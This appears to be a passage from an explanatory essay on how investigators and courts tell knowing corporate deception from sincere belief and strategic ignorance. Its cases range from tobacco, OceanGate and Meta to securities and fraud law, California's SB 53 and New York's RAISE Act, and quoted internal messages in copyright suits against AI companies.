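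Meta also took part in a larger study. Before the 2020 US election, it worked with academics who paid some users to leave Facebook or Instagram for several weeks. In 2025 the researchers reported that leaving slightly improved users' emotional state on average. This study weakens any claim that Meta avoided the question entirely, but it does not explain why the company ended Project Mercury. The allegations come from opponents who chose which internal messages to quote, so those messages cannot establish what the people who stopped Project Mercury were thinking.

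### Telling avoidance from ordinary neglect

The sociologist Linsey McGoey argues in *The Unknowers* (2019) and earlier work that people often produce and use ignorance, so it is more than a gap that research has not yet filled. An organisation that can show it did not know about a danger can deny liability after a disaster and keep its authority. In her research on British drug regulators and antidepressants, she argued that regulators can also benefit from ignorance, because admitting that they had evidence of harm would expose their failure to act.

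This explains why ignorance can persist even when finding out would cost little. But it could easily make every unanswered question look suspicious. A company can study only a tiny fraction of what might go wrong with its products, so something it didn't study will always turn out to matter. Someone looking back after an accident will notice the missing test and may forget the thousands of others that nobody ran either.

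A fairer test is based on what people knew when they decided against the study. If they knew it would be cheap compared with what was at stake and relevant to a decision or public claim the company was making, and they expected bad news, that is good evidence of deliberate avoidance.

| Case | Cheap? | Relevant? | Expected bad news? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris closes its laboratory, 1984 | Yes: it already had the staff, equipment and running experiments | Yes: the industry denied that nicotine was addictive | Yes, if DeNoble remembers the explanation correctly |
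| OceanGate fails to act on Titan's sensor data, 2022 | Yes: it had already recorded the data | Yes: it planned to take more passengers down | Unclear: people had heard a loud bang, but investigators could not tell why the company did not act |
| Meta ends Project Mercury, 2020 | Probably: it had already begun the work | Yes: the study concerned its users' mental health | Disputed: Meta blames the method |

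The question about bad news is usually the hardest to answer, because it depends on what people expected, which they rarely write down. It helps to check whether the company welcomed similar research when the results were favourable, as Philip Morris did with the finding about withdrawal.

A founder who sincerely believes his product is safe is harder to judge, because he expects a good result and may think testing is a waste of money. That reason no longer applies if a competent outsider offers to run the test for free. If he still refuses, and has no other good reason such as protecting a trade secret, he is probably less sure of the result than he claims.

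## What evidence can tell a liar from a believer?

A founder who turns down a free safety test gives outsiders a hint about what he believes, but honest founders sometimes turn one down too. Most evidence about sincerity has this weakness. Such evidence supports an accusation of lying only if liars produce it more often than honest people do, and its strength depends on how much more often.

### What a damning memo is worth

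Suppose that before opening any files, an investigator puts the chance that a firm is lying about a risk at 30%. Suppose also that a search turns up a damning memo in 60% of lying firms and in 10% of honest ones, where the memo's writer was exaggerating or wrong. Of 100 such firms, 30 are lying, and 18 of those have a memo. The other 70 are honest, and 7 of those have one. So 18 of the 25 firms with a memo are lying, and finding a memo raises the chance that a firm is lying to 72%.

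Now suppose lawyers search millions of pages. Many more honest firms, perhaps 40% of them, will have at least one alarming sentence in their files. That makes 28 honest firms with a memo alongside the 18 lying ones, so finding a memo raises the chance that a firm is lying only to 39%, even if the wording is the same as before.

Both results follow from one rule:

odds of lying afterwards = odds beforehand × (how often liars produce the evidence ÷ how often honest people do)

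The odds beforehand are 3 to 7. The small search multiplies them by 60 ÷ 10 = 6, and the large one by only 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5.

This slightly understates the value of the large search, which should also catch more liars. If it finds a memo in 95% of lying firms, the chance that a firm with a memo is lying rises to about 50%. A large search is also more informative when it finds nothing, because the chance of lying then falls to about 3%. But this holds only if people at lying firms write down what they know, and some firms tell them not to.

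Nobody knows the real percentages, but the rule explains why some memos are much better evidence than others. An honest firm may well employ someone who once wrote something alarming. It is much less likely to have a record, as Philip Morris did, of its head of research telling its president about a specific danger two years before the president denied that danger on television.

### Disagreement, quotation and hindsight

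People inside an honest firm disagree about risk, and the larger the firm, the more likely it is that someone has written down the most pessimistic view. If each of 50 engineers has an independent 2% chance of warning in a memo that a product is dangerous, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the product later fails, that memo will look like proof that the firm knew, although the other 49 engineers may have had good reasons to disagree. To show that an executive lied, his accusers need evidence that he read the memo and believed its author over the others.

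Lawyers also choose which sentences to quote. The memo's author may reject the alarm in the next paragraph, or may have been arguing the worst case at a manager's request. Both Meta and ExxonMobil have accused their critics of cherry-picking, and readers need the whole document and the replies to it to judge that complaint. Counting every available document, including the reassuring ones, is better still, and Supran and Oreskes did this with Exxon's. The count shows how common a view was inside the firm, though it can't include documents that the firm destroyed or never released.

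Hindsight makes selective quotation more persuasive. After the American housing market crashed in 2007–2009, an official inquiry concluded that "Alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions". Lawsuits turned up emails in which people who put together mortgage investments called them garbage. Readers who know that prices fell can easily conclude that Wall Street saw the crash coming, because they will pick out the warnings that came true and pass over the confident emails and the warnings about disasters that never happened.

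### What insiders do with their own money

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, investigated what people on Wall Street had believed by checking how they bought and sold their own homes. They picked 400 mid-level managers in mortgage securitisation (packaging home loans into investments) from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. They compared the managers with 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise real estate law. Managers who expected a crash should have sold homes in 2004–2006, or at least avoided buying more.

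The managers showed little sign of either. In 2005 they made about 12 purchases of a second or more expensive home per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. After adjustments for age and for owning several homes, only the difference from the analysts was statistically significant. Measured against keeping the homes they started with, the managers' buying and selling from 2000 to 2010 did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts'. Bonuses may explain some of the purchases, but the analysts worked for similar firms and earned bonuses too.

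This is good evidence that the typical manager did not foresee the crash, because he had a strong reason to protect his own savings. But a minority could have known without changing the average much. The study also did not cover the managers' other investments, or what they thought of the risky loans they were packaging. A manager could have called those loans garbage and still expected the price of his own house to rise, so the emails and the house purchases may both reflect what managers believed. The purchases also do not show why the managers were wrong, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not distinguish between possible reasons. The managers may have believed what they were paid to believe, or made an honest mistake that many others made.

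A test like this works only if the insider would suffer from the danger he denies. Stockton Rush's dives in Titan meet that condition, because he was trusting his life to the hull he called safe. Holding company shares often doesn't meet it. A tobacco executive could know that cigarettes kill people and still keep his shares because he expects sales to continue. People may also keep their employer's shares out of loyalty, which is one reason Cheng and colleagues looked at houses instead.

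Whether insiders risk their own health is a difficult test for similar reasons. A cigarette executive who smokes may be addicted, or may think the pleasure is worth the risk. In general, an insider who freely takes the same risk as his customers is probably sincere, but one who avoids it, or keeps his children away from it, may only be cautious.

### What insiders tell different audiences

Researchers can sometimes detect a gap between what people say in private and in public without private documents, by comparing what one person tells two audiences. In *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009) did this with analysts who advise investors on shares. An analyst publishes a recommendation, such as "buy", and a forecast of the company's profits. Small investors tend to take the recommendation at face value, while large ones allow for its usual upward bias.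 The company's managers like high recommendations, but just before they announce their results they prefer a low forecast that they can beat.

An analyst who is sincerely too optimistic should be optimistic in both recommendations and forecasts, while one who is trying to please managers and attract small investors should issue a high recommendation and a low forecast. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that, among analysts whose own bank had handled the company's share issues, those with the most positive recommendations made the most negative forecasts. Analysts without that tie showed no such pattern on average.

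An analyst could honestly like a company's long-term prospects while expecting a poor year, but that doesn't explain why the pattern appeared only among analysts whose banks did business with the company. Passing the test doesn't prove that an analyst is sincere, because one who is optimistic in both places may still be exaggerating in one of them.

*Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy" While Whispering "Sell"?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024) looks for signs of private advice in cases where an analyst publicly recommended a share while fund managers connected to the analyst were selling it. Fund managers may sell for many reasons, so the sales alone prove little. However, these managers were also more likely to vote for such analysts in industry competitions, apparently in return. Among the shares the analysts had recommended, those bought by managers who voted for them did better than those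 the same managers sold. Although there is no record of the conversations, this suggests that the analysts were giving the managers better information than the public got.

### Old opinions and private bets

Money cannot have created a view that an expert held before he was paid, but he may since have stopped believing it. Clarence Cook Little's early doubts about the case against cigarettes are weak evidence of what he believed after the Surgeon General's report of 1964. An analyst's optimism can also accompany money without resulting from it, because, as Malmendier and Shanthikumar point out, a bank may seek a company's business because its analyst already likes the company.

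Paying people to be accurate tests what they believe now. Suppose a founder says there is a 1% chance of a serious accident next year. A researcher privately offers him a bet in which he wins $1,000 if there is no accident and pays $20,000 if there is one. If he believes his own figure, he should expect to gain 0.99 × $1,000 − 0.01 × $20,000 = $790. The bet favours anyone who puts the risk below 1 in 21, or about 5%, so refusing it suggests he thinks the risk is higher.

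He may also refuse the bet because he finds it distasteful to bet on people getting hurt, or because an accident would ruin him just when he had to pay. Accepting a public bet is ambiguous too. A founder with $100 million in shares might risk $20,000 he expects to lose, since the publicity could be worth far more. Private bets work better, which is why the experimenters who paid advisers and debaters for accuracy usually kept the answers confidential. But an executive is unlikely to take part in such an experiment while his company is under suspicion.

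### How people react to bad news

A believer who gets a bad result will often dispute it openly, because he thinks the test was faulty and has no reason to fear showing it to a competent critic. A liar is more likely to hide the result, or to change his wording just enough to keep it literally true. Someone avoiding knowledge will not ask for the result. These differences are useful but not reliable, because a believer may also hide a result that he thinks outsiders will misread. Concealing a result therefore proves that someone wanted to mislead people about it, but not that he thought the product was dangerous.

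People can also change from believers into liars as bad news accumulates. In *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting* (2012), Schrand and Zechman read the enforcement releases on 49 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had pursued over misstated accounts. They classified only 13 of the cases as fraud, based on signs such as executives enriching themselves. Their 2011 summary of the research places well-known scandals such as Enron and Tyco in this group.

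The other 36 cases began with figures that were too optimistic but not necessarily dishonest. When the expected profits did not arrive, the executives had to cover the shortfall from the earlier figures and keep up the appearance of growth, so they deliberately misstated the accounts by increasing amounts. Similar companies had similar changes in their underlying earnings, so the executives in the 36 cases were probably more optimistic to begin with, not just unluckier.

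The fraud cases more often involved invented revenue or hidden debts, and the executives continued, and even increased, the false reporting after business improved. Someone who is only covering up an honest mistake should want to stop once business improves. However, the classification depends on accounts that the SEC wrote after it had decided the companies were at fault.

A founder whose optimistic safety claim starts to look wrong is in a similar position to the executives of those 36 companies, because withdrawing the claim would reveal that his earlier assurances were unfounded. His accuser has to find the date when he first hid a bad result.

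### Tone and wording

People who try to spot a liar by watching him do hardly better than a coin toss, and police officers and judges do no better than students. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined research from 206 documents in which 24,483 people had tried to tell lies from truths without special aids or training. On average they were right 54% of the time. They correctly identified 47% of the lies but mistook 39% of the truths for lies. An investigator who starts with a 30% estimate that a speaker is lying should therefore raise it only to 34% when a typical person judges the speaker to be lying.

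Part of the problem is that people look for the wrong signs. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent, so a polished executive is more likely to be believed than a nervous engineer, whichever of them is telling the truth. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, an analysis by Bond and DePaulo found that people believed liars who looked credible more often than truth-tellers who did not.

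Even a perfect lie detector would clear a sincere founder, however dangerous his product. It would show only that he believed what he said.

Computers do somewhat better with transcripts. Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, studied what chief executives and finance chiefs said in calls with investors about quarterly results between 2003 and 2007. They labelled a call deceptive if the company later corrected those results in a way that suggested serious wrongdoing, using four definitions of "serious". Their model counted words of different kinds, such as pronouns and emotional words. Given one deceptive call and one truthful call, it rated the deceptive one as more suspicious 57% to 67% of the time, depending on the speaker and the definition, compared with 50% for guessing.

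The model is a real improvement on guessing, but it is of little use for accusing anyone. Under the strictest definition of deception, which required SEC enforcement action, fewer than 2% of the finance chiefs' calls were deceptive. The model flagged the most suspicious tenth of calls, which included 27% of the deceptive ones, but only about one flagged call in 21 was deceptive.

The model can also mistake sincere people for liars. Deceptive chief executives used extremely positive words more often and anxious words less often, as an overconfident believer would. Larcker and Zakolyukina assumed that executives knew when their accounts were wrong, but Schrand and Zechman's 36 cases suggest that some may not have known at first. Some of the calls labelled deceptive may therefore have been sincere. Executives also rehearse for these calls, which makes lies harder to detect from the wording.

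The content of a statement is usually more informative than its style. A founder who says his product is "incredibly safe" could be lying or just enthusiastic. If he says that no unit has failed, investigators can check whether he had already received a failure report. A change in wording can also help, because it may show that someone noticed a problem with the old version. Purdue's staff seem to have noticed one when they narrowed the claim on OxyContin's label.

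The table lists the evidence an investigator would typically expect from each pattern. A liar and a believer differ most in what they write privately, what risks they take themselves and how they treat bad results. Someone who avoids finding out is harder to recognise because he leaves less evidence of any kind.

| Test | Knowing deception | Sincere motivated belief | Strategic ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
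| Private documents | They contradict his public statements | They are about as optimistic as his public statements, or explain bad results away | They contain few results, and perhaps advice not to ask |
| His own money, health or family | He avoids the danger if he can | He takes the same risks as customers | He may be cautious if he suspects a danger |
| His view before he had a stake | It may have been different, or he may once have believed what he now says | It may have been the same but less firm | He may never have had one |
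| A private reward for accuracy | His answer moves towards the evidence | His answer hardly changes | He may finally read the results |
| New evidence of danger | He hides it or words his claims around it | He disputes it, often openly | He leaves it unread or stops the study |
| Tone | Confident, if he has rehearsed | Confident | Confident or vague |
| Specific factual claims | Some contradict what he knew when he made them | They match what he believed, even if they are wrong | He makes them without checking |

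## When does the law require proof that a company knew?

Evidence of sincerity helps a defendant in court only if the claim depends on what somebody believed. Under some American laws, a company that honestly thought its product was safe will lose just as a lying one would. Under others, sincerity is a complete defence. Lawyers call the guilty state of mind that a fraud claim must prove scienter. The main standards run from the easiest to prove to the hardest:

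| Standard | What the other side must prove about the defendant's mind | What a sincere believer can plead |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Nothing | Nothing about his belief, only that the product was sound or the statement true |
| Negligence | He knew of the risk or should have known | "I checked as a careful person would, and my belief was reasonable" |
| Recklessness | He knew of a substantial, unjustified risk and went ahead | "I did not recognise the risk" |
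| Willful blindness | He thought the fact highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it | "I thought it unlikely" |
| Knowledge | He was aware of the fact | "I believed the opposite" |
| Intent to defraud | He meant to deceive someone, usually for money or property | "I meant what I said" |

Real statutes often combine these. The burden of proof also differs between civil and criminal cases. In most civil cases the claimant only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

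### When an honest belief is not enough

The three Purdue executives pleaded guilty to a strict liability offence, so what they believed about OxyContin was irrelevant to their guilt. Similarly, a customer hurt by a badly made product can usually sue the manufacturer without proving that anyone there knew of the defect or was careless.

In a negligence case, the belief also has to be reasonable. Clifford's shipowner would probably lose, because a careful owner would have had the ship inspected. Companies face a demanding version of this standard. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for an insulation worker made ill by asbestos. The court held that manufacturers must know what an expert in their field would know and must test their products.

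If a jury decides that a careful company would have run a test, not knowing the result is no defence. Companies therefore have less to gain from avoiding such tests.

### Opinions in a share prospectus

A company that offers shares to the American public normally files a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the statement contained an untrue statement of an important fact, or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company can't defend itself by showing that it was careful, but its directors and the banks selling the shares can escape liability if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds for their beliefs.

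It is less obvious how this applies to an opinion. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, stated in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought its shares then sued too, but expressly declined to accuse anyone of fraud. The Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) identifies three ways in which a statement of belief can make a company liable:

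- The speaker does not hold the belief.
- The sentence also contains a false fact. A chief executive who believes her televisions are the sharpest "because we use a patented technology" has also stated that the company uses one.
- The statement leaves out facts about how the speaker formed the opinion, or what he knew, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from it.

A sincere statement of opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because the opinion is wrong. If a chief executive sincerely says "I believe our televisions have the highest resolution", she has not made an untrue statement of fact, even if a rival launched one with a higher resolution last month. Without "I believe", the same sentence would be an untrue statement of fact, even if she had never heard of the rival.

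A sincere believer's greatest legal risk is leaving out the basis of his opinion. The statement "We believe our conduct is lawful" could mislead investors if the company had not consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers had advised the opposite. But a company does not have to report every dissenter. In the court's example, six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer doubts it. Leaving out the junior lawyer's doubts would not make the opinion misleading, even if he turned out to be right. This partly addresses the problem that somebody at a large firm will nearly always have written down a worry.

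The investor also has to identify the particular facts that the company left out. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether the pension funds had done so.

Under the traditional philosophical definition of lying, Sartre's prisoner lied about his comrade's hiding place even though he was accidentally right. The court departed from this definition by not holding a company liable under section 11 if it disbelieves its own opinion but turns out to be right, because the statement is unlikely to have harmed anyone.

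### How warnings protect a company

Investors have to read an opinion together with the hedges and disclaimers around it. A company can therefore protect itself by explaining the basis of its opinion or making clear how tentative it is.

A warning is much less useful if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors pursue such a claim against Facebook. The company had warned that others might misuse its users' data when, according to the investors, it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. OceanGate's waivers had a similar weakness because they left out the cracked hull.

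In September 2026, as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included a spoof list of risk warnings. In one, the company did not guarantee that its products would not cause the collapse of civilisation. A real warning could be nearly as bleak and still reveal little about what managers privately fear, because it protects the company legally whether or not they are afraid.

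The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives forecasts extra protection, known as the safe harbour for forward-looking statements. In a private lawsuit, a company is not liable for a forecast if it labelled the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. The company is also not liable if the investor cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. Several appeals courts treat either condition as enough, so adequate warnings can protect even a speaker who did not believe the forecast.

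The safe harbour does not cover statements a company makes in its first sale of shares to the public, when investors know least about the company. It also does not cover statements about the present.

### What the speaker actually believed

The classic English case on fraud, *Derry v. Peek* (1889), was also about a prospectus. A tramway company told investors that it had the right to use steam power. It still needed official consent, which the directors assumed was a formality, but it mostly failed to get it. The House of Lords ruled that the directors had not committed fraud, because they honestly believed what they had written. The next year, Parliament made directors liable for untrue statements in prospectuses unless they had reasonable grounds to believe them.

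American courts widely adopted *Derry*'s test for fraud, according to the Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc* (2023). A false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or does not care whether it is true. The press officer who would say anything therefore has no defence if his statement is false, even though he never believed the product was dangerous.

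*SuperValu* was a dispute over what pharmacies billed government health programmes for drugs, which often had to be their "usual and customary" price. SuperValu and Safeway matched competitors' discounts, such as Walmart's $4 for a month's supply, but allegedly billed the programmes at higher prices. According to the plaintiffs, Safeway charged $10 for a 90-day supply of one cholesterol drug in 94% of its cash sales, while reporting prices as high as $108. In emails, SuperValu executives called their discount scheme a "stealthy approach".

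The lower courts ruled for the pharmacies because a reasonable person could have thought that "usual and customary" meant the ordinary retail price. They considered it irrelevant whether the executives had thought so. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the test is what the defendant believed when it sent the bill, not an interpretation its lawyers came up with afterwards. The justices compared the pharmacies to a driver who passes a sign reading "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds" after a police officer has told him that anything over 50 mph is unreasonable. He can't excuse driving at 80 by pointing out that someone else might have understood the sign differently. The Court did not decide what the executives had believed.

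The case was about claims for government money, but its reasoning is also useful for vague words about risk, such as "safe", "low" and "addictive". A tobacco executive could defend himself by showing that he used "addictive" in Maurice Seevers's narrow sense, but not just by showing that Seevers used it that way.

*SuperValu* also protects sincere believers, since the court accepted that an honest misreading might have been forgivable. The court did not decide whether someone can be reckless under the same statute for failing to notice a risk so obvious that he should have known about it.

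### Willful blindness

In the leading case on willful blindness, Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. The fryer had no American patent markings because Pentalpha had bought it outside the United States. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's design. He found no relevant patent, and Pentalpha began selling its fryers to an American company.

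In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a company is liable for encouraging others to infringe a patent only if it knew it was doing so, but that willful blindness counts as knowledge. A company is willfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately acts to avoid learning of it. Recklessness, which is merely knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, is not enough, and neither is negligence, which is not knowing of a risk one should have known about.

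The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) describes this as the first time the court had held that willful blindness could substitute for actual knowledge, and suggests that the test might apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that willful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not stretch a statute by analogy. He was right that the states of mind differ, but the majority relied on the traditional view that people who deliberately avoid the truth are as much to blame as people who know it.

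Many people who avoid information are not willfully blind under this test. A sales director who leaves a file of test results unopened is willfully blind only if he thinks it highly probable that the results are bad. A vague suspicion might make him reckless. It is also debatable whether leaving a file unopened is a "deliberate action", whereas cancelling a test or ordering staff not to report the result clearly is. A founder who skips a test because he is sure the product will pass is not willfully blind, though he may be negligent.

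*SuperValu* describes "deliberate ignorance" somewhat more broadly, to cover someone who is aware of a substantial risk that his statement is false and intentionally avoids checking. The sales director would find it harder to escape liability under that wording.

A company lawyer stopped Victor DeNoble from telling Shep Pollack of Philip Morris whether nicotine was addictive. Under *Global-Tech*, it would be hard to prove that Pollack had deliberately avoided knowing unless he had arranged the interruption or welcomed it as a way to avoid the answer.

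### Good faith and wire fraud

Wire fraud is a scheme to get money or property by deception using electronic communications, such as phone calls, emails or broadcasts. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant specifically intended to defraud. Good faith is a complete defence because someone who honestly believes what he tells investors does not intend to deceive them.

But the defence depends on the particular statement. Elizabeth Holmes's hopes for Theranos could not excuse false claims about its existing device. American judges often tell juries that believing everything will work out in the end does not excuse a false statement made to get money now.

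Defendants rarely admit what they were thinking, so juries mostly infer intent from circumstances. In the civil racketeering case against the tobacco companies, which was based on mail and wire fraud, the D.C. Circuit said that intent can be inferred when company research establishes a fact, internal memos acknowledge it, and a senior executive then publicly denies it. The memos need not have reached the executive. This makes fraud easier to prove, but it could also lead a court to find intent in an executive who had sincerely rejected his scientists' conclusions.

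### Can a company know what no employee knows?

In the earlier example, the spokeswoman who reassured the public had never heard of the toxicologist's worrying result. If everyone involved acted honestly, a court has to decide whether it can combine what each of them knew.

Courts can sometimes establish what a company knew by combining what its employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals, and an appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. Otherwise, a company could avoid knowing things by dividing the information between departments.

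According to the D.C. Circuit, however, whether a company intended to defraud depends on the state of mind of the officers and employees who made, ordered or approved the statement. The tobacco companies argued that Judge Kessler had instead pooled knowledge from across each company and treated it as intent. The appeals judges were "dubious" about that approach but did not rule on it, because she had also found enough evidence of intent by individuals.

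Some of that evidence was direct. Besides Wakeham's information about pregnancy, the judges cited a Philip Morris lawyer's 1977 warning to Joseph Cullman that research funded jointly by several cigarette companies had concluded that smoke causes emphysema.

When it asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, R.J. Reynolds (2010) argued that nobody had found that any individual said something he believed to be false. That is hard to reconcile with the finding about Cullman, but it more fairly describes the many statements for which Kessler inferred what a speaker knew from his position. Her inference is most convincing when the research was central to the business and the speaker's job required him to follow it. It would be weak against the spokeswoman, who had no reason to see the toxicologist's result. On the facts given, the company might "know" of the danger under a law that requires only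 knowledge, but it would not have committed fraud unless someone meant to deceive the public.

### California's and New York's AI laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models, known as frontier models. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains that these developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

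The statute's definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), is narrow. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
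- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A company that lied about whether its chatbot harms teenagers' mental health would therefore not break this part of the law, even if the chatbot harmed thousands of them in separate cases.

A founder who has convinced himself to dismiss every bad test result may be speaking in good faith, but to qualify for the exemption he must also show that his statement was reasonable. According to a legislative analysis by the California State Assembly, lawmakers added the exemption while narrowing the bill. Without it, a careful developer who made an honest mistake could have broken the law. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A developer counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds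 $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

One commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* objects that the clause gives AI companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk, since they can't be punished for a misleading statement they never make. This is a reasonable concern about interviews and blog posts, but large developers must still send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Those summaries are confidential, so the public could still hear less.

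New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version prohibited developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements in documents produced under the Act, the National Law Review reported. A developer that sincerely believed its statements were accurate could not have broken that rule.

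Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amended clause as a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. That is very close to California's wording. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the two laws as now similar in many respects, with a few important differences. Someone who sincerely believes the risk is low is more exposed to liability under a ban on misleading statements than under a ban on knowing falsehoods, and so has more need of an exemption like California's.

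### "We judge the catastrophic risk to be low"

Suppose a frontier AI company publishes this sentence in its prospectus and on its website when the available evidence points to a serious risk. The person responsible could be a liar who has read the test results and thinks the risk is high, a believer who has read them and explained each one away, or an avoider who thought the next test would probably go badly and cancelled it. The likely results are:

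| Standard | Liar | Believer | Avoider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for a defective product | Company liable if the model counts as a product, was defective and caused harm | Same | Same |
| Section 11, for the prospectus | Company liable, because he does not hold the opinion | Company liable if it left out bad results that undercut the opinion | Company liable if investors would expect a proper assessment and it did not disclose that he had cancelled one |
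| Negligence | Liable | Liable if a careful developer would have recognised the risk | Liable if a careful developer would have run the test |
| SB 53 | Company violates it, because he lacks good faith | Exempt only if the statement was reasonable | Probably a violation, since he had cancelled the test that would have checked it |
| Recklessness | Liable | Not liable if he never recognised a substantial risk | Probably liable |
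| Willful blindness | Not needed, because he knows | Not liable | Liable if he thought a serious risk highly probable |
| Actual knowledge | Liable | Not liable | Not liable, unless willful blindness counts as knowledge |
| Intent to defraud | Liable if he meant to get money or property by deception | Not liable | Depends on whether he meant to mislead; in some cases recklessness is enough |

The rows on negligence and fraud also hold only if the sentence caused the harm each claim requires. Section 11 compensates investors for losses on their shares, so it would not compensate a member of the public injured by the model.

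The believer's company could avoid much of its liability over the prospectus by disclosing, in a sentence or two, that several tests had gone badly and why its managers discounted them. Investors could then judge the opinion for themselves. The liar could make the same disclosure and would still be misreporting his own belief, but he would be harder to catch.

A liar loses under every standard that applies to him, but only if someone can prove what he thought. If he left no revealing records, a jury may be unable to tell him from someone who sincerely believed what he said. Claimants therefore often choose a law that does not require proof of dishonesty, as the pension funds did when they sued Omnicare under section 11.

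## What do lawsuits and leaks show about AI companies' private views?

Lawyers have begun to get internal records from AI companies like those they once got from cigarette makers. So far, most of these records concern copyright, some concern harm to users, and very few concern the catastrophic risks that California's SB 53 addresses. Courts have tested hardly any of this evidence. One side's lawyers chose most of the published quotations, and many of the documents behind them are still sealed.

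### Copyright and harm to publishers

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its largest financial backer, Microsoft, in December 2023 for training AI models on millions of its articles without permission. Other news publishers have brought similar suits. The companies rely on fair use, a rule in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Judges must consider whether the copying harms the market for the original, so it matters whether people use ChatGPT instead of reading the articles it was trained on. OpenAI's public position, in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, is that its uses "do not substitute for, or harm, the markets for the original works".

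In September 2026, the publishers filed a brief that quotes the companies' staff. The examples below come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defence*, The Indian Express's *'Largest theft of labour'* and Common Dreams.

| Speaker | What the publishers quote | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT | OpenAI's products are "largely substitutive, period" and will become more so | Internal message |
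| Brent Hecht, Microsoft's director of applied science | Millions of people will soon consider the copying "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions" | Internal memo, January 2023 |
| Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director | OpenAI may build systems that "substitute for the labor" of people who define culture | Message to Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, 2020 |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | "ah nice", on hearing of a way around the Times's paywall | Internal message |
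| Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive | Getting information from a chatbot "has substituted" for going to the source | Sworn testimony |

Outsiders can't check these quotations against the full documents. Mother Jones, one of the plaintiffs, writes that only the lawyers may see the originals. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping 'the largest theft of labor'* reports that the documents remain sealed or redacted at both companies' request. Common Dreams describes the memos themselves as unsealed, but Mother Jones, as a plaintiff, is more likely to know. If the quotations are unfair, the companies could show this by agreeing to release the rest of the documents, though they may have trade secrets to protect.

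Hecht's memo has attracted the most attention, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. When he wrote of "astonishing theft", he was predicting what millions of people would think, but some news reports presented this as his own verdict. He does seem to have held strong views himself, since Common Dreams quotes him as writing that the practice made "a complete mockery" of fair use. Microsoft replied that he was expressing an individual perspective. In a court filing, it described him as an academic whom it employed "to present divergent and asymmetric perspectives" and who did not make decisions. Memos that disagree with the company are to be expected from someone in that role.

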